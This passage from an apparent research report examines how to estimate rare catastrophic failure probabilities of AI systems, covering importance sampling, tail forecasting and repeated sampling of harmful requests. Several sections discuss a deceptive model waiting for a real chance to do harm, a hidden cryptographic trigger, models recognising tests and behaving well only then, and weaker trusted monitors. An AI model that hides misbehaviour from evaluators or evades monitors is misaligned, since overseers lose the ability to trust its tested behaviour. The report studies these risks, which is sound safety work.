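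A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A bug in a widely used Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists. For alignment, the theory is probably the weakest of the three, since nobody has a well-tested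 theory of what goals a trained system will have.

Ord and colleagues point out that when the calculated risk is close to zero, a flaw in the argument could mean that the true risk is much higher, but not much lower. They also argue that assurance can be good enough even though any argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the added risk. If two arguments each have an independent 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the added risk falls from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. As with safeguards, a shared assumption would remove much of that benefit.

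The two terms can differ greatly, as they did in the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than one in 10^40. With an estimate that low, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physics or the reasoning is wrong.

This kind of doubt can erase the difference between two strategies. Suppose developers calculate a one in a billion chance of catastrophe for strategy H and a one in a million chance for strategy K. The argument behind each calculation has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The total risk is then about 1.0 in 100,000 for H and 1.1 in 100,000 for K, so H's thousandfold advantage shrinks to about 10%. If H's argument were slightly more complicated and had a 0.12% chance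 of being flawed, K would be safer. In such a case, an evaluator should spend more effort comparing the arguments than the calculated probabilities.

A doubt of that size hardly affects A and B, whose estimated risks are much larger. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the case for each is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. A's total risk becomes 1.09% and B's 1.36%. Expected loss still ranks A ahead, but by a much smaller margin. ES at 99% now ranks them equal, because both probabilities are above 1%, so the worst 1% of outcomes are all catastrophes under either strategy.

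### Records that only survivors can read

Humanity's survival of every technology so far is another possible source of evidence, but a limited one, because people can only look back on a past that they survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose a kind of disaster strikes half of all worlds like ours and kills everyone in nine cases out of ten. Of every 100 worlds, 50 have no disaster, 45 lose everyone and 5 survive one. Only 5 of the 55 worlds that still have people, about 9%, have a disaster in their records. People who estimated the probability of disaster from their own history would usually greatly underestimate it.

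The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this is a bias that needs correcting. Suppose the people in one of these worlds have a clean record and want to know whether the chance of disaster was 50% or 10%. They had a 50% chance of surviving with a clean record if the higher figure is right, and a 90% chance if the lower one is. Their record therefore favours the lower figure by 1.8 to 1, exactly as it would if the disaster never killed anyone. Someone who corrects for the supposed bias takes survival for granted first, so the chances of a clean record become 50/55 and 90/91, which favour the lower figure by only about 1.09 to 1.

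People disagree about whether their own survival is evidence of how dangerous the past was. In a well-known thought experiment, a firing squad of fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner. The prisoner could never have observed being killed, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, which suggests that survival can be evidence. Those who would correct the historical record for survivorship bias reply that anyone looking back would find that they had survived, however dangerous the past was.

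The dispute makes little practical difference for AI so far. It affects only failures that would leave nobody to record them, so it does not apply to results from contained tests. The history is also very short. Even taken at face value, five years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above about 45%, with 95% confidence.

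## What have tests of AI models shown about estimating rare failures?

Researchers cannot test estimation methods on real catastrophes, so they use rare but mild failures, such as a harmful answer. They estimate the failure's probability from a small sample and check the estimate against a much larger one. Most of the methods use either importance sampling or extrapolation. Importance sampling makes the failure more frequent in the sample, then corrects the estimate for that change. Extrapolation measures how close a model comes to failing on the inputs in the sample and extends the pattern to rarer inputs.

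Importance sampling works as follows. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In 500 tries, a tester has a 95% chance of never seeing it. A second model gives the same answer once in ten tries, so 500 tries produce about 50 cases. Since the answer is 1,000 times as likely under the second model, the tester counts each case as 1/1,000 of a case. The estimate is 50/500/1,000, or one in 10,000, with a typical error of about 13%. In general, if p(x) is the probability of output x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the second, then

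P(failure) = the average of p(x)/q(x) over outputs x drawn from the second model, counting zero whenever x is not a failure.

The formula's estimates are correct on average as long as the second model can produce every failure the first can. But if the second model rarely produces some kind of failure, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low.

### Estimating failures that nobody can find

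Developers often deal with rare failures through adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that this search can miss a catastrophic input because there are too many inputs to try. It proposes treating the testers' method as a random process that generates inputs, and estimating the probability that this process will produce a catastrophic input, even if it has never produced one.

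The hardest case it considers is a model that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a real chance to do harm. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for a real chance. If it did so once in a trillion tests, testers would never see it. But a harmless model is even less likely to take a catastrophic action by accident, so an estimate of the chance of such an action could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still be good enough to tell the two models apart.

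Without an example of the failure, the estimate has to come from the model's internal structure. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only when 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). As with layered safeguards, a shared cause would make this estimate far too low. If a one-in-a-million event could activate all 20 features at once, the true probability would be at least 10^34 times as high.

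Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested both families on very small language models with one, two or four layers. To stand in for a failure, they used the model producing a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured those probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

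Importance sampling gave the best estimates. One extrapolation method came second, and the other barely beat guessing the same number every time. The second-place method splits the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register a one-in-a-billion event, provided the two parts really are independent.

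Importance sampling can estimate how often a model fails only if it finds inputs that cause failures, and Wu and Hilton describe a case where it can't find them. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen string, but the string's probability can be calculated by treating the output as random. A deceptive model could exploit this by misbehaving only when it sees the solution to a puzzle that nobody has solved yet.

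Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. This is the worst kind of error here, because the failure would then have no effect on any law-invariant measure. The method that recombines internal activity avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability. Their own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, is less biased.

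The scoring rule determined which of these two methods did better. Wu and Hilton's rule scores an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − log(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. With this larger penalty for underestimating, the recombination method could win because its errors were overestimates. With roughly equal penalties for both kinds of error, Parulekar and Liu's method won on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. So an evaluator's attitude to risk can affect the estimated probability before anyone chooses a risk measure.

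### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. An automated judge classified each answer as harmful or not.

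| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | With 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to give one for about 63% of requests. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge makes such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

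The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Model M gives harmful answers 1% of the time to 10% of requests, and never to the rest. Model N gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times to every request. With one answer per request, M's average failure rate is 0.1% and N's is 0.01%. After 10,000 answers per request, M has given at least one harmful answer to 10% of requests and N to 63%.

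N is still the safer model for most purposes. If a single harmful answer could cause a catastrophe and each user asks a new question, the risk depends on the average failure rate, which is lower for N. M is safer only against someone who keeps repeating one request without knowing which requests work. The share of requests that ever get a harmful answer is therefore a poor way to rank models by their chance of catastrophe, although it does reveal failures that testers would miss if they sampled only one answer per request.

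Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match their brute-force estimates when they used importance sampling. This check is weak for the rarest failures because the brute-force estimates are imprecise there, even with 10,000 answers. A request that gets 10 harmful answers out of 10,000 could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Their main comparison also left out requests with no harmful answers in the brute-force sample, which are likely to have the lowest probabilities of a harmful answer.

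Another AI model then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not designed to make the requests more effective, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who measures this probability precisely for one wording can therefore be badly wrong about the next user's wording.

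Estimates for many wordings were more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request must have had some wordings in both groups. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would work for new kinds of request.

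### Extending the line

A company may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p of a bad output for each test request, then forecast the highest p among a much larger number of requests. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect these points to lie on a straight line, so they fit a line and extend it to rarer scores.

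Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10^(−6) probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^(−4) probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. A straight-line forecast assumes it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, which gives a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

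In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 requests based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes in the main test, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores, not only the highest. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would give one specific wording of the dangerous information, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. A smaller test with randomly sampled answers also gave good forecasts.

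Jones and colleagues also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, while varying its general instructions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. These behaviors are closer to the failures alignment researchers worry about, though a model's answers may not match what it does with real power.

None of these forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and the test requests always came from the same distribution as the later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labelled as toxic, where the failure was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They identify two assumptions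 that the method needs:

- **A straight tail.** The highest scores must stay on the line all the way out to the size of the deployment. If very high scores are more common than the line implies, the forecast is too low.
- **A representative test set.** The test must include the kinds of input that cause the highest scores in deployment.

The second assumption can fail even when the test requests are a fair random sample. Suppose one request in 50,000 is of an unusual kind that makes a model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of including at least one, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. The other requests may carry no information about this kind, in which case a better way of drawing the line would not help.

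Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large mock deployment, and train the model so that a line through the test scores predicts the highest scores in the mock deployment. In a maze-like grid with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and the error itself by a factor of about 4. In a game where users try to extract a password from a language model, it cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by a factor of about 8.

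In the grid, training the agent only to perform better cut the squared error by a factor of 15, and the new method did no better until the researchers added a statistical correction to both. On the toxic prompts, they used a gentler version of the new method, designed to change the model as little as possible. It cut the squared error by a factor of only 3.2 and did not improve the forecast for 7 of the 40 sets of prompts held back from training.

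Training a model to be more predictable can also make it less safe. When the researchers trained the password model without a safeguard against raising its risk, and without reshuffling the inputs, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method blocks changes that would directly raise a risk score. The researchers also checked that this version had not moved the leaks to a part of the reply that the score ignored. In 8,064 longer replies, the original version of one model revealed the password 388 times and the trained version never did.

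An evaluator might reasonably value predictability for its own sake. Some coherent risk measures take the highest expected loss over a range of plausible probabilities. If two strategies have the same best estimate, the one with the more reliable forecast has a lower risk under such a measure, because its range is narrower.

### Which inputs should count?

A failure probability always refers to some distribution of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes that distribution explicit. Its method, RareTrap, converts random numbers into short strings of text using the vocabulary of a second language model. It then searches for severe failures in stages. The first stage finds the level of severity that the worst 10% of answers reach. Each later stage generates new prompts whose answers reach the previous stage's level, then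 finds the worst 10% of those answers. Three stages reach the worst 0.1% of answers using a few thousand prompts.

The failures were answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeated themselves almost endlessly, which waste money but do little other harm. On the same distribution of prompts, the chance of an over-long answer ranged from 0.4% to 100% across ten openly available models. Changing the distribution shifted the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. One Nemotron model gave over-long answers to 54.5% of prompts from one distribution and 0.9% from another.

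Even when two models are tested on the same prompts, the measured difference between them can depend on the distribution those prompts come from. With one distribution, a newer Nemotron model and Qwen3.8-27B had almost the same chance of giving a repetitive answer, 5.7% and 5.0%. With another, the chances were 0.61% and 0.09%, a roughly sevenfold difference.

Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are not estimates of what happens in deployment. Their prompts are nearly random strings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of them before Claude Sonnet 4.6 could answer. That makes it hard to interpret their finding that GPT-5.4 was about 39 times as likely as Sonnet to give an over-long answer.

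In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes. They report that when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

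The technology site AlgeriaTech reports that the estimated rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and sometimes by a factor of about ten, and that the method cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that limit would happen 5,000 times a day. The method is useful for common misbehaviour, and it revealed one kind that OpenAI had not known about, but the tolerable rate for a catastrophe would be far below this limit.

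People may also use a more capable model in ways that old conversations don't reflect. Williams and colleagues note that agents that use tools such as web browsers are also difficult to simulate, because the simulation has to invent realistic results for each action the new model takes.

### When a model recognises the test

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Williams and colleagues note that models can generally recognise most safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take its awareness of tests into account. The newsletter Transformer reported that the safety organisation Apollo Research found higher rates of such awareness in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial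 evidence for or against its alignment.

Tests can rank two strategies in the wrong order if one of them produces a system that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a system under strategy A behaves the same in tests as in use, so its measured chance of catastrophe is the true 0.1%. A system under strategy B has a true chance of 0.4%, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, so testers would measure 0.04%. B would appear less than half as dangerous as A. More tests of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking, and no choice of risk measure could correct it.

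An evaluator who knew the 90% figure could correct for it by multiplying B's result by ten. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions could greatly understate how often the model recognises tests. The correction also assumes that the tests the model fails to recognise are otherwise like real use.

Neither family of methods solves this problem. Extrapolation fails if a model's behaviour in tests it recognises does not show what it would do elsewhere, because the test set is then unrepresentative. Importance sampling works only if the second model brings out the hidden behaviour. The Alignment Research Center hoped to avoid both problems by analysing the model's internal structure, but had not yet beaten importance sampling in its experiments. It also admits that its approach could miss a model that misbehaves only on an input the testers cannot generate.

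### From harmful answers to catastrophes

Suppose a system under strategy A handles a billion requests a year, any of which could cause the catastrophe. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the chance per request is about one in a trillion. Wu and Hilton tested probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for single tokens from tiny models. For harmful answers from larger models, Angell and colleagues' brute-force checks are already unreliable at around one in 10,000. Applying these methods to catastrophes therefore requires extrapolating across many untested orders of magnitude.

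The errors are also large compared with the differences that matter. Strategy B is four times as likely as A to cause a catastrophe, but a forecast in these studies counts as good if it is within a factor of ten. The methods could perhaps tell apart two strategies whose risks differ a thousandfold, but probably not A and B.

Another difference is that researchers can produce a harmful answer thousands of times and delete it, which they can't do with a catastrophe. Importance sampling depends on making failures happen, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. Testers would need a detector that recognises a catastrophic plan before it is carried out. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted AI system to inspect the stronger one's proposed actions, but says it does not yet know how to build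 a good enough detector, since the stronger system might find harmful actions that the weaker one could not recognise.

Most of the tests also judge a single answer. A real catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions, during which people could notice and intervene. Catastrophe could therefore be less likely than the rate of bad answers suggests, but its probability is also much harder to estimate.

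### Which risk measures could be calculated?

These methods estimate different quantities, and each quantity supports different risk measures.

| What the test estimates | What an evaluator can calculate from it |
|---|---|
| The probability of one type of failure | The chance of exceeding a threshold. Given a fixed loss L for the failure, also expected loss, variance, VaR, ES and the other law-invariant measures |
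| The probability of reaching each of several levels of severity | VaR at the corresponding confidence levels, and limits on the mean and ES if losses have a known maximum |
| The highest failure probability among n requests | A high quantile of risk across requests, which is not the VaR of the loss |

RareTrap's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 illustrate the second row. At a medium reasoning setting, the longest 10% of answers had at least 492 tokens, the longest 1% at least 1,022, and the longest 0.1% at least 2,243. If length is the loss, these are the VaRs at 90%, 99% and 99.9%. About 0.023% of answers reached 6,000 tokens and were cut off at 6,003. The 99% ES of the length is therefore between about 1,200 and 2,600 tokens. Without the cut-off, the ES would have no upper limit, because a few answers might have continued indefinitely.

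Other graded scores work the same way, including the harm scores that RAD used to reduce ES in training. The tail index is harder to estimate because such scores usually have a maximum and the tests cut off long answers.

All these figures are for a single answer. If losses are additive, the expected loss for a year is the average loss per answer times the number of answers. VaR and ES for a year also depend on whether failures happen together, as when thousands of users discover the same weakness in the same week. An evaluator could learn something about this by testing many copies of a system under the same conditions.
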